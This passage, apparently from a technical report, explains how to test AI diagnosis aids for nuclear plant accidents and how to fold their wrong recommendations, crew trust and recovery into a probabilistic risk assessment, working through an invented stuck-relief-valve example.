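Some researchers use a second simulator as a stand-in for the plant. *Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning* reports that a model trained on one simulator could diagnose accidents properly on the simulator of a different type of plant. This is a harder test than using the training simulator again, but two simulators may share simplifications.

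### Testing on randomly sampled accidents

The most direct estimate comes from drawing accidents at random from those the plant might have, simulating them and counting the aid's errors. Engineers already test conventional software this way. In *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability*, researchers from Brookhaven and Idaho National Laboratories estimate a test reactor control system's failure probability per demand, in a form that a PRA can use. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) describe the method in full in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, published by the NRC. Software fails when the way people use it triggers a defect. Similarly, a gap in an aid's training causes errors only when an accident falls within it.

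A good aid may make no errors in the test. That doesn't make its error probability zero, but it does limit how high it could be. If the true probability is p, the chance of n accidents without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no errors in 300 accidents, the limit is 0.99 percent. With three errors in 300, the best estimate is 1 percent and the limit rises to about 2.6 percent. For the 45 accidents used for one of the models by Kim and colleagues, the formula gives a limit of 6.4 percent, which is too favorable to the model because the test accidents had probably appeared in training.

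The number of tests needed grows quickly as the target failure rate falls. STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety regulator, cites a requirement that a reactor's emergency shutdown fail less than once in 100,000 demands. Showing this by error-free tests alone would take 300,000 of them. Bye contrasts the 94 percent accuracy that AI engineers may talk about with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. A diagnosis aid can be less reliable than a shutdown system because a crew decides whether to act on its advice, but a few hundred tests can't support a claimed error rate of one in 10,000.

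The limit holds only if the test accidents are independent and drawn from the same mixture that the plant will face. Repeating an accident adds no information if the model always gives the same output for the same input, which Bye says machine-learning algorithms can do to a certain extent. A language model may answer differently each time, so testers would need to run it several times on each accident.

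The result also applies only to the version tested. Aseeri trained the same design five times with different random seeds. Four of the copies identified at least 98 percent of familiar accidents correctly, but the reported average was 95.2 percent, which implies that the fifth identified only about 83 percent. A plant that retrains its aid should therefore repeat the tests.

### Re-weighting the tests

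If stuck relief valves make up 5 percent of small leaks at the imaginary plant, as assumed earlier, a random sample of 300 small leaks would contain only about 15 of them. Even if the aid got all 15 right, the upper limit on its error rate for that form of leak would be 18 percent. The testers can instead simulate many more stuck relief valves, then calculate the overall error rate by weighting each form's error rate by its expected share.

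Suppose they run 200 pipe breaks, with 2 errors, and 100 stuck valves, with 60. The raw error rate is 62 in 300, or 21 percent, which describes no real situation. The weighted rate is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.04

The shares are uncertain. If stuck valves made up 10 percent of small leaks, the weighted error rate would be 0.07. A form that nobody simulated gets no weight, which makes the average error rate too low. The analyst should also keep the separate rates of 1 percent and 60 percent for the PRA, since crews follow wrong advice more readily in some forms of an accident than in others.

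### Searching for failures on purpose

Re-weighting only works for forms of an accident that somebody has thought of. An ATHEANA team can look for others with its usual search for deviation scenarios and check whether the aid would misdiagnose each one. Developers can also vary the size, place and timing of a fault in the simulator until the diagnosis changes. Shorthill and colleagues' method maps how densely the training data cover each combination of readings, and the sparsely covered combinations would be a sensible place to start.

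When the search finds a failure, the team can estimate the aid's error rate in that region by simulating many accidents close to the one it found. It also has to estimate the share of real accidents that fall in the region, using equipment records or expert judgment, as it does for any other error-forcing context.

Reporting the share of cases that failed in a deliberate search as an overall error rate makes the aid look worse than it is. A search that finds no failures can also give false comfort, because the team didn't choose its cases at random and so can't use the 3 ÷ n formula.

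### Failing the sensors one at a time

Testers measure the effect of bad signals by replaying a simulated accident with one signal frozen, drifting, noisy or missing. The models by Kim and colleagues use 19 signals, so four faults for each signal would give 76 altered versions of every accident. The analyst then multiplies the aid's error rate under each fault by the probability of that fault.

Shorthill and colleagues did a small test of this type on a neural network that estimates the temperature at the centre of the fuel in an experimental reactor. Operators can't usually measure this temperature, and the estimate is meant to guide their actions. During a simulated loss of coolant flow, the researchers made one temperature reading drift upwards by 0.1°C per second. About 65 percent of the network's estimates (1,310 of 2,001) were then off by more than 10°C, versus 16 percent across the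 comparable test set without drift.

Failing one sensor at a time misses faults that occur together, such as when a lost power supply freezes several readings. It can also lead the analyst to treat a dependent fault, such as the imaginary plant's false valve signal, as an independent one with a small probability. Replaying old data also leaves out how the automatic controls and the crew in a real plant would respond to the false signal and change the course of the accident.

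### Logs from normal operation

A plant could run the aid for a year or two without showing its output to operators, then compare the log with what happened. This is the only method here that uses the plant's own sensors throughout. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) reports outliers, missing values and noise in reactor recordings, and notes that operators may differ in how they respond to similar conditions. The log would show how often such problems cause the aid to err, and how often it reports a fault in a healthy plant.

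Operating records contain almost no accidents. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025), which tested a fault detector on data from Purdue University's research reactor, names the scarcity of abnormal events as one of the main challenges. If 100 reactors used the same aid and each had a particular accident once in 1,000 years, there would be one case every ten years on average, and collecting 300 cases would take 3,000 years. A long record of correct output in normal operation is therefore poor evidence of how the aid performs in accidents, although operating records can supply the sensor fault frequencies that the previous method needs.

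### Expert judgment

Where no tests exist, the analyst can ask a panel for an estimate, using the elicitation procedure in ATHEANA's 2007 guide. The panel needs people who know what the training data contain and instructors who know how accidents vary. For each form of an accident, it would look at the most similar accidents in the training data and any results from tests with failed sensors.

Such a panel has less basis for its estimates than one that judges crews. An instructor can imagine being an operator and has watched others make the same error, but nobody has comparable insight into a neural network. Kim and colleagues tried three versions of a network that differed in only one mathematical function. With a method added for recognising unfamiliar accidents, the versions detected 99, 89 and 38 percent of steam line breaks. The researchers had no explanation for the difference, and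 a panel is unlikely to have predicted it. Experts are probably more useful for judging how often a form of accident occurs than how the aid will respond to it. They should also give their estimates before seeing the developer's accuracy figure, because they would otherwise start from that figure.

### Rating plausibility

The tests produce wrong outputs, some of them absurd. To estimate how many are plausible, the analyst can mix them with correct outputs and show them to licensed operators without revealing which are wrong. Without the correct outputs, the operators would soon learn to reject everything. For each case, they would see the aid's advice and the control-room displays from that moment, and would have perhaps 30 seconds to accept the advice, reject it or ask for a check.

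A wrong output counts as plausible unless the crew rejects it, because a crew that wants to check it may still be persuaded. If crews judge 40 wrong outputs and fail to reject 24, the estimated plausibility is 0.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.75. If the tests turned up no errors, the analyst can use wrong outputs from the deliberate search or the sensor tests instead, or set the plausibility to 1.

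These ratings will probably be too low, because operators who know that the exercise includes wrong advice will be more suspicious than a crew during an accident.

The plausibility factor can also discount for implausible advice twice. The 0.35 probability of following wrong advice in the dermatology experiment already covers any wrong answers that were easy to dismiss, so multiplying it by a plausibility of 0.6 would make the result too small. The factor applies only to a probability of following plausible advice, such as the starting value of 0.5 for an unfamiliar accident.

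### Published error rates on accidents absent from training

An ordinary classification model always chooses from the list of accidents in its training data, so it is wrong whenever the real accident isn't on the list. Its confidence score may not reveal the error. Kim and colleagues write that neural networks tend to be nearly 100 percent confident even in such cases, and *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (2023) describes the same overconfidence in diagnosing faults from nuclear plant sensors.

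Researchers have therefore added detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs. They test a detector by withholding one type of accident from training and counting how often the detector flags it. When the detector misses such an accident, the crew sees a confident wrong diagnosis.

| Accident withheld from training | Study | Flagged as unfamiliar | Wrong diagnosis without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam line break, three versions of the model | Kim and colleagues | 99%, 89% and 38% | 1%, 11% and 62% |
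| Tube rupture, or leak of reactor water | Kim and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Steam line break | Aseeri | 36% | 64% |
| Tube rupture, leak of reactor water, or feedwater line break | Aseeri | About 100% | About 0% |
| Control rod withdrawal or insertion, load rejection, or letdown line break | Aseeri | About 100% | About 0% |
| Moderator dilution | Aseeri | 9% | 91% |

All these figures come from simulators. Kim and colleagues' figures are also optimistic, because they are for the detector setting that worked best, and choosing that setting required data on the withheld accident. Aseeri compared eight detection methods on a wider range of accidents, and the method Kim and colleagues had used came last, although the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

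Detectors flag nearly all accidents that look unlike anything in training and very few that resemble a familiar accident. Aseeri explains that a steam line break shares symptoms with the accidents that remained in training, notably tube rupture. Moderator dilution, a gradual fall in the concentration of the boron that restrains the nuclear reaction, changes the readings so slowly that most of the data look familiar. Copies of the same model also differ, which the averages don't show. The 9 percent average for moderator dilution has a standard deviation of 20 points over five copies, as would happen if four copies flagged none of these accidents and the fifth flagged 44 percent.

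A flag may also arrive too late. Yang and Kim (2019), in *An accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification*, tested a model on a steam line break that was not in its training data. The diagnosis kept changing, and the "untrained event" signal appeared only in the later part of the run. In Aseeri's tests, the median time to a flag was 290 seconds for the accidents that the detector recognised most reliably. The crew at Three Mile Island was cutting back injection at about the same point, roughly five minutes after the accident began.

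### Idaho's filter for unfamiliar inputs

Shorthill and colleagues took a similar approach with their fuel temperature network. They trained it on 125 simulated accidents in which one of two coolant pumps slowed down. For each new set of readings, their filter compares the readings and the network's estimate with the three most similar points in the training data. It accepts the estimate only if the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. They tested the filter on three sets of 255 accidents, with 510,000 estimates in each set, and counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than 10°C off.

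| Test accidents | Wrong without the filter | Wrong but accepted by the filter | Correct but rejected by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 16% | 0 | 11% |
| Hotter fuel | 21% | 0 | 60–68% |
| Cooler fuel | 24% | 0 | 46% |

The last column gives the share of correct estimates that the filter rejected. For hotter fuel, it gives a range because two tables in the report conflict. One includes 108,590 wrong estimates, while the other lists every rejected estimate as correct.

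The zeros are impressive, but they come from 255 accidents per set, not 510,000 independent trials, so the upper limit is about 1.2 percent of accidents in each set. They also depend on how far a reading can be from a training point before the filter stops treating it as familiar. When the researchers set this distance to reject as few correct estimates as possible while still blocking every wrong one in the training data, about 500 wrong estimates got through on the first test set. They recommend a more cautious setting, which would reject more correct estimates.

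They also propose a formula for the network's reliability, which multiplies its performance on the training data by the average similarity of new inputs to that data. A network with perfect training performance and an average similarity of 0.95 would have a reliability of 0.95. Subtracting this from 1 does not give an error probability for a PRA, because similarity is not a probability of being right. On the accidents with hotter fuel, fewer than a third of the estimates passed the similarity threshold, yet 79 percent were correct. The researchers acknowledge that the formula is incomplete because it omits drift and changes in operating conditions, and they recommend judging each estimate as it arrives.

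### Whether flagging lowers the number

A detector reduces the probability of a plausible wrong recommendation, but by less than the fall in errors suggests. An accident that resembles a familiar one is hard for the detector to flag, and the resemblance also makes the wrong diagnosis easy for a crew to believe.

Suppose that four unfamiliar accidents are equally likely and an aid without a detector gets all of them wrong. Its diagnoses of three accidents are odd and have a plausibility of 0.3. The fourth accident looks like a familiar one, and its wrong diagnosis has a plausibility of 0.9. The average probability of a plausible wrong recommendation is 0.45. The aid is then given a detector that flags the three odd diagnoses every time and the fourth 36 percent of the time, as in Aseeri's result for steam line breaks. Unflagged wrong diagnoses fall by 84 percent, from 1 to 0.16 per accident,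 but the probability of a plausible one falls by only 68 percent, to 0.14. An analyst who kept the old average plausibility of 0.45 would calculate 0.07, half the right figure. Operators should therefore rate the plausibility of the errors that the detector misses.

The detector also has drawbacks. A flag withdraws the wrong diagnosis without supplying the right one, so the crew must work unaided again. Frequent flags on correct diagnoses could teach operators to ignore them, and if doubtful diagnoses are usually flagged, an unflagged one may seem more convincing. Aseeri's method lets the plant choose how often the detector may wrongly flag a familiar accident. With this limit set at 5 percent and a safety margin applied, the detector still caught about 81 percent of unfamiliar accidents. A 1 percent limit with the same margin required about 222 simulated accidents for calibration, but only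 142 were available, so the detector flagged nothing.

For the stuck relief valve at the imaginary plant, the easiest way to reduce the uncertainty is to simulate that accident a few dozen times and see what the aid displays. Without such a test, the closest published case is the steam line break, which the detector also misclassified as a familiar event. That case suggests a starting value of about 0.6 for the probability of a wrong diagnosis without a flag, with a range from nearly 0 to 0.9. The probability that the wrong diagnosis is plausible is probably about 0.9, since a diagnosis of overfilling agrees with the rising level that the crew can see. For ordinary pipe breaks, 300 random tests without an error would justify an upper limit of 0.01 on the probability of error.

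## A worked analysis with a wrong recommendation

The team at the imaginary plant now repeats its analysis of the pressurizer leak, assuming the control room has a diagnosis aid. The human failure event is still too little injection during a small leak. The unusual form of the leak is still the stuck relief valve with the false light, and in that case the aid may wrongly recommend throttling the injection pumps. All the plant's numbers are invented, although the dependence values used for recovery come from published guidance.

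### The event tree

The tree starts with a small leak and has four forks. The first separates the stuck relief valve from all other small leaks. The second depends on whether the aid's advice is right, the third on whether the crew throttles the pumps, and the fourth on whether anyone corrects the error in time. The team leaves recovery until last because it is the hardest to estimate.

| Input | Stuck relief valve | Other small leaks |
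|---|---|---|
| Share of small leaks | 5% | 95% |
| Aid wrongly recommends throttling | 60% | 1% |
| Crews that follow the wrong advice | 60% | 10% |
| Crews that err when the aid is right | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Crews that err after rejecting wrong advice | 0% | 0% |

Both 60 percent figures are close to the starting values that the published experiments suggest. Crews follow wrong advice less often in the other leaks because a pipe break makes the pressurizer level fall, which plainly contradicts a diagnosis of overfilling. The 0.2 percent matches the IDHEAS-ECA result for a routine leak. The zeros in the last row are a simplification that the team later drops.

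Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives its share of all small leaks.

| Form of the leak | Aid | Crew | Calculation | Share of small leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck valve | Wrong | Throttles the pumps | 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 | 0.01800 |
| Stuck valve | Wrong | Rejects the advice | 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.40 | 0.01200 |
| Stuck valve | Right | Throttles the pumps | 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.002 | 0.00004 |
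| Stuck valve | Right | Leaves the pumps running | 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.998 | 0.01996 |
| Other | Wrong | Throttles the pumps | 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.10 | 0.00095 |
| Other | Wrong | Rejects the advice | 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.90 | 0.00855 |
| Other | Right | Throttles the pumps | 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.002 | 0.00188 |
| Other | Right | Leaves the pumps running | 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.998 | 0.93862 |

The probability that a crew follows wrong advice during a small leak is 0.01895. Errors made despite right advice add 0.00192, so the human error probability before recovery is 0.0209. The stuck valve accounts for 86 percent of this probability, although it causes only one small leak in 20. If the plant had a small leak once in 1,000 years, a crew would wrongly throttle the pumps during such a leak about once in 48,000 years.

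### Aid errors and crew errors in the same leaks

An analyst might skip the first fork of the tree and use averages instead. Across all small leaks, the aid is wrong 3.95 percent of the time, and the average probability that crews would follow wrong advice is 12.5 percent. Their product is 0.0049, about a quarter of the 0.01895 from the tree. Both averages are correct, but multiplying them gives too low a result because the aid is usually wrong in the same leaks in which crews usually believe it.

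Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed this problem in breast cancer screening. A computer tool marks suspicious features on X-ray films, and a specialist decides whether to recall the patient. In one of their models, the chance that the tool and the specialist both miss a cancer is the product of their average failure probabilities plus a covariance. The covariance measures how far the two tend to fail on the same cases. For the leak, the same formula gives

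0.01895 = 0.0395 × 0.125 + 0.0140

The covariance is almost three times the product. It would be zero if the aid were equally accurate in both forms of the leak, and negative if crews were most sceptical of the aid where it was least accurate.

That model assumes that the specialist examines the films before looking at the tool's marks, and Strigini and colleagues doubted that specialists reliably work this way. They were also unsure whether anyone could estimate the covariance. Their alternative needs neither. It uses the person's error rate when the machine is wrong and when it is right:

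P(error) = P(error | aid wrong) × P(aid wrong) + P(error | aid right) × P(aid right)

0.0209 = 0.48 × 0.0395 + 0.002 × 0.9605

The 0.48 is the crew's average probability of following the aid across wrong recommendations, not across leaks. It is much higher than 0.125 because 76 percent of the wrong recommendations occur when the valve is stuck. This second formula applies to a crew that sees the aid's panel from the start, so the team can't treat the crew's diagnosis as independent of the aid's.

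Strigini and colleagues also asked when a designer should accept a less accurate tool because it fails on different cases from its users. In the leak example, suppose the developers retrain the aid on many pressurizer leaks, so that it is wrong in 20 percent of stuck-valve leaks but also in 5 percent of the others. Its average error rate rises from 3.95 to 5.75 percent, yet the human error probability falls from 0.0209 to 0.0126. A designer who compared only average accuracy would keep the original aid, even though it is more dangerous.

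Splitting the leaks into two forms removes only the correlation between aid errors and crew responses that comes from differences between the forms. Some stuck-valve leaks may be harder than others for both the aid and the crew. Suppose the aid is wrong in 90 percent of the harder half and crews follow its wrong advice 80 percent of the time, while in the easier half these figures are 30 and 40 percent. The averages are still 60 percent for both, but crews follow wrong advice in 42 percent of stuck-valve leaks instead of 36 percent. The team can avoid this mistake by measuring how often crews follow wrong advice on leaks that the aid really gets wrong, instead of planting errors in randomly chosen ones.

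### Comparison with the plant without an aid

Without an aid, the ATHEANA example gave a total of 0.0245. Its experts counted only errors that nobody corrected in time. To make the comparison consistent, the team reuses the experts' error rates here as rates before recovery.

| | Without the aid | With the aid | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, stuck valve | 0.30 | 0.36 | +0.0030 |
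| Error rate, other small leaks | 0.01 | 0.003 | −0.0067 |
| Total | 0.0245 | 0.0209 | −0.0036 |

The aid lowers the total by 15 percent, but it makes the stuck valve more dangerous. All of the improvement comes from ordinary leaks, which crews already handled well.

Even this improvement depends on the zeros in the last row of the inputs. A crew that rejects wrong advice still has to find the stuck valve. If such crews err as often as crews without an aid, the error rate for the stuck valve becomes

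0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.30) + 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.43

The total is then 0.0246, which eliminates the benefit. This version is probably a little pessimistic, because a crew that has rejected one explanation is already looking for another. The true total for these inputs should lie between 0.0209 and 0.0246.

### Which inputs decide the answer

The next table varies one input at a time in the simpler version of the tree. The last column gives the value above which the plant would be better off without the aid, before recovery.

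| Input | Value used | Range tried | Total with the aid | Aid does harm above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck valve's share of small leaks | 5% | 2–10% | 0.0101–0.0388 | 10.4% |
| Aid wrong, stuck valve | 60% | 10–90% | 0.0059–0.0298 | 72% |
| Crews follow, stuck valve | 60% | 20–85% | 0.0089–0.0284 | 72% |
| Aid wrong, other leaks | 1% | 0–2.6% | 0.0199–0.0224 | 4.9% |
| Crews follow, other leaks | 10% | 5–35% | 0.0204–0.0232 | 48% |
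| Crews err when the aid is right | 0.2% | 0.1–1% | 0.0199–0.0286 | 0.58% |

The total depends mostly on the three inputs for the stuck valve. The most important is the aid's error rate in that case, which alone can change the total fivefold and is also the easiest to measure. The aid's accuracy in ordinary leaks, which developers are most likely to advertise, has little effect on the total.

Whether the aid helps depends heavily on the last row. In the tree, right advice cuts crew errors in ordinary leaks from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. If right advice did not help crews in those leaks, the total would be about 0.0286. Showing in a simulator that the error rate with right advice is below 0.58 percent would take about 520 exercises without an error, far more than one plant's crews could run in a reasonable time. The error rate without the aid is just as uncertain. If it were also 0.2 percent,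 as IDHEAS-ECA suggests, the total without the aid would be 0.0169, and installing the aid would raise it by almost a quarter.

The mixture of cases in a trial can also change whether an aid appears to help or harm, as it could for the pilots' icing aid. Strigini and colleagues saw the same problem in a trial of the screening tool, where cancers were far more common than in actual screening. If half the leaks in a simulator trial at the imaginary plant came from stuck valves, crews would err in 18.2 percent of exercises with the aid and 15.5 percent without it. The aid would look harmful in the trial, although with the same error rates for each type of leak, it would reduce total errors in the mixture of leaks that the plant expects.

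### What could reveal the error

The fourth fork covers recovery, which here means restoring injection before the core is damaged. The team goes back to its ATHEANA list of cues and notes how each one is connected to the aid.

| Possible cue | Connection with the aid | Value as a check |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve light | Same false signal | None |
| Consulting the aid again | Same model and inputs | None until a new reading changes the diagnosis |
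| Temperature of the discharge pipe | The aid may use it, but the reading is true | Weak, because the pipe is always warm |
| Margin below boiling, on the back panel | Comes from true pressure and temperature readings that the aid also uses | Strong if someone goes to look |
| Water in the containment sump | The aid does not use it | Strong but late |
| Technical advisor or relief supervisor | May read the aid's panel first | Strong only if they start from the displays |

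An operator can check an aid's advice against the sensors they share unless those sensors are faulty. At the imaginary plant, the pressure and temperature readings are correct but the aid misinterprets them, so an operator who reads the margin below boiling can still discover the leak. At Fort Calhoun the pressure gauge was faulty, and an aid using it would have relied on the same false margin as the crew.

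People can also share the aid's error. A technical advisor who arrives and reads "overfilling, 0.92" on the panel starts with the diagnosis that misled the crew. The plant could reduce this risk by requiring the advisor to check the displays before looking at the aid.

### Dependence between the error and its recovery

According to the NRC, no opportunity to correct an error is truly independent of the error itself. Choosing a recovery factor in IDHEAS-ECA is much like analysing the dependence between two errors, so the NRC refers analysts to its separate guidance on dependence.

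*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) covers pairs of human failure events in the same accident sequence. The analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. For recovery, the first failure is throttling the pumps and the second is failing to restore injection. If setting the probability of the second failure to 1 would not change the final PRA result, the analyst can skip this analysis.

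Otherwise, the analyst first checks for complete dependence, in which the second failure is certain. Dependence is complete if both actions use the same procedure, a problem with that procedure is a likely cause of the first failure, and there is no opportunity to recover from the problem between the two actions. Dependence is not complete at the imaginary plant because it has time, later procedure steps and a technical advisor outside the crew. Kichline and colleagues wrote the test for procedures, but the same reasoning should apply to an aid. If the aid selects the procedure for both actions and nothing outside the aid prompts a check, a cautious analyst would set the second probability to 1.

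The next step is to look for five links between the failures: the same functions or systems, closeness in time, the same personnel, the same location and the same procedure. Each link has one or more ways of affecting the second action, and each of these has a low, medium or high value unless the analyst can justify leaving it out. An analyst who cannot choose a level must take the high one. The dependent probability is

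P = 1 − (1 − P₂) × (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂) × …

where P₂ is the probability of the second failure considered alone and each D is the value for one effect.

The effect that matters most here is a wrong belief that the crew carries from the first action into the second. Kichline and colleagues' example is Three Mile Island, where the operators did not add water because they did not think they needed it. The value is 0.05 if the first failure leaves the crew biased or the scenario partly unfamiliar, 0.1 if it does both, and 0.3 if it leaves them with a wrong picture of the situation that closely concerns the second action. A crew that thinks the reactor is too full has exactly that kind of wrong picture. If 10 percent of crews would fail to restore injection for other reasons, an invented figure, the dependent probability is

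1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.37

This is equivalent to a recovery factor of 2.7.

The false valve signal belongs in P₂, not D, because Kichline and colleagues tell analysts to leave out of D any conditions that would have existed without the first failure. If the crew's main chance of recovery depended on the valve light, P₂ would be about 0.3, the IDHEAS-ECA value for misleading information, and the result would be 0.51.

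An analyst who follows the steps literally can count one wrong belief three times. The two actions share a system, a crew and a procedure. The list for each of these links includes a wrong picture of the situation, with high values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.35. Entering all three gives 0.71 instead of 0.37. Kichline and colleagues provide a summary table so that analysts can look for such duplicates, but also tell them to assess each link in isolation.

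An analyst can leave out the wrong belief if something is likely to correct it, such as different procedures for the two actions or extra people with a reason to review what the crew is doing. New cues count only if extra people are available and have time to notice them. Kichline and colleagues also think a wrong belief is difficult to sustain when crews are well trained on procedures that respond to symptoms instead of a diagnosis, which supports Dougherty's side of the Fort Calhoun dispute. That argument is weaker at the imaginary plant, where hurried crews may satisfy the level condition and skip the other one.

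Their rule that a successful related action between the two failures normally breaks the dependence may not suit an aid. The crew may trust the aid more after succeeding at something else it recommended.

### What recovery does to the comparison

The team uses 0.37 for errors with a stuck valve, with or without the aid, because the crew believes the reactor is overfull in either case. For other leaks it uses 0.1, because the falling level soon contradicts the mistake.

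| Stuck-valve errors that nobody corrects | Total without the aid | Total with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, no dependence | 0.0025 | 0.0021 |
| 37%, wrong belief persists | 0.0065 | 0.0070 |
| 51%, main cue also false | 0.0086 | 0.0095 |
| 100%, complete dependence | 0.0160 | 0.0183 |

When recovery depends on the crew's belief, the aid makes the plant slightly less safe. It removes errors in ordinary leaks, most of which crews would have corrected anyway, and adds errors that they are less likely to correct. The aid starts to reduce safety when about 22 percent of crews fail to correct a stuck-valve error. The comparison also favors the aid, because it assumes that crews are no harder to persuade when a panel repeats the wrong diagnosis.

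In the more detailed dependence analysis, the analyst uses IDHEAS-ECA to recalculate the probability of the second failure, updating any influencing factors that the first failure changed. If the only change is a mismatched mental model, which has a value of 0.026 for understanding, the dependent probability is about 0.12, and the aid still reduces the total. So the choice between the quick and the detailed analysis can determine whether the aid appears to help.

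Evidence from elsewhere does not settle the choice. In THERP, a 1983 method whose dependence equations are still in use, the probability of a second failure is a weighted average of 1 and the probability it would have if the failures were independent. The weight on 1 is 5 percent for low dependence, 14 percent for moderate and 50 percent for high. The formula of Kichline and colleagues is algebraically the same when there is a single effect, so their 0.3 lies between moderate and high dependence. But Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the THERP weights never had a documented basis and that the handbook recommended revising them when data became available.

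Yang and Park estimated the weights from student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions the estimates ran from about 20 to 100 percent, and six were above 30 percent. That favours the higher probability, but only weakly. Each pair had 12 to 16 trials with one or two double failures. They list no pairs without a double failure, so the range leaves out pairs with no sign of dependence. Starting up a reactor is also very different from responding to a leak.

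The guidance may still change. The NRC's *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), a notice about the guidance, invited public comments until 26 January 2026.

### Faults a reviewer should look for

Most faults in an analysis like this leave a visible sign in the tree or in the sources of its numbers.

| Fault | How it shows | Effect in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Using one average error rate and one average following probability | The tree has no fork for the form of the leak | 0.0049 instead of 0.0190 for wrong advice followed |
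| Using a following probability that is a share of all decisions | The value is only a few percent, and its source counts cases in which the advice was right | With 2.3%, 0.0009 instead of 0.0190 |
| Treating rejection of wrong advice as success | The branch has an error probability of zero | 0.0209 instead of up to 0.0246 |
| Adding the hazard of the false light to that of the aid | The stuck-valve error rate is the sum of the rates with and without the aid | 0.66 instead of 0.43 |
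| Assuming that right advice helps crews | No crew data support the error rate with right advice | 0.0209 instead of up to 0.0286 |
| Including recovery on one side of the comparison | The figure without the aid comes from an analysis with a different definition of the error | A fall of 71% instead of a rise of 7% |
| Applying one recovery factor to every branch | The analyst divides the final total by a single number | With a factor of 10, 0.0021 instead of 0.0070 |
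| Counting a check that uses the same false signal | The list of cues does not give the source of each reading | A failure to correct of 0.37 instead of 0.51 |

A reviewer can find several of these by recalculating the stuck-valve branch by hand and comparing it with the total. If one form of the leak contributes less to the total than its share of wrong recommendations would suggest, the analyst has probably averaged something.

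A missing form of the accident is harder to spot, because the shares of the remaining forms still add up to one. If nobody had thought of the stuck valve, the team would have treated every small leak as ordinary and reported 0.003 before recovery, a seventh of the right answer, without making any calculation errors. The reviewer therefore has to check how the team searched for forms of the accident. Two warning signs are a record that lists deviation scenarios without the aid's response to each, and a set of test accidents that matches the aid's training data. The reviewer can also ask an instructor to describe a leak that would fool a good crew, then ask the developers what the aid displays when they simulate it.
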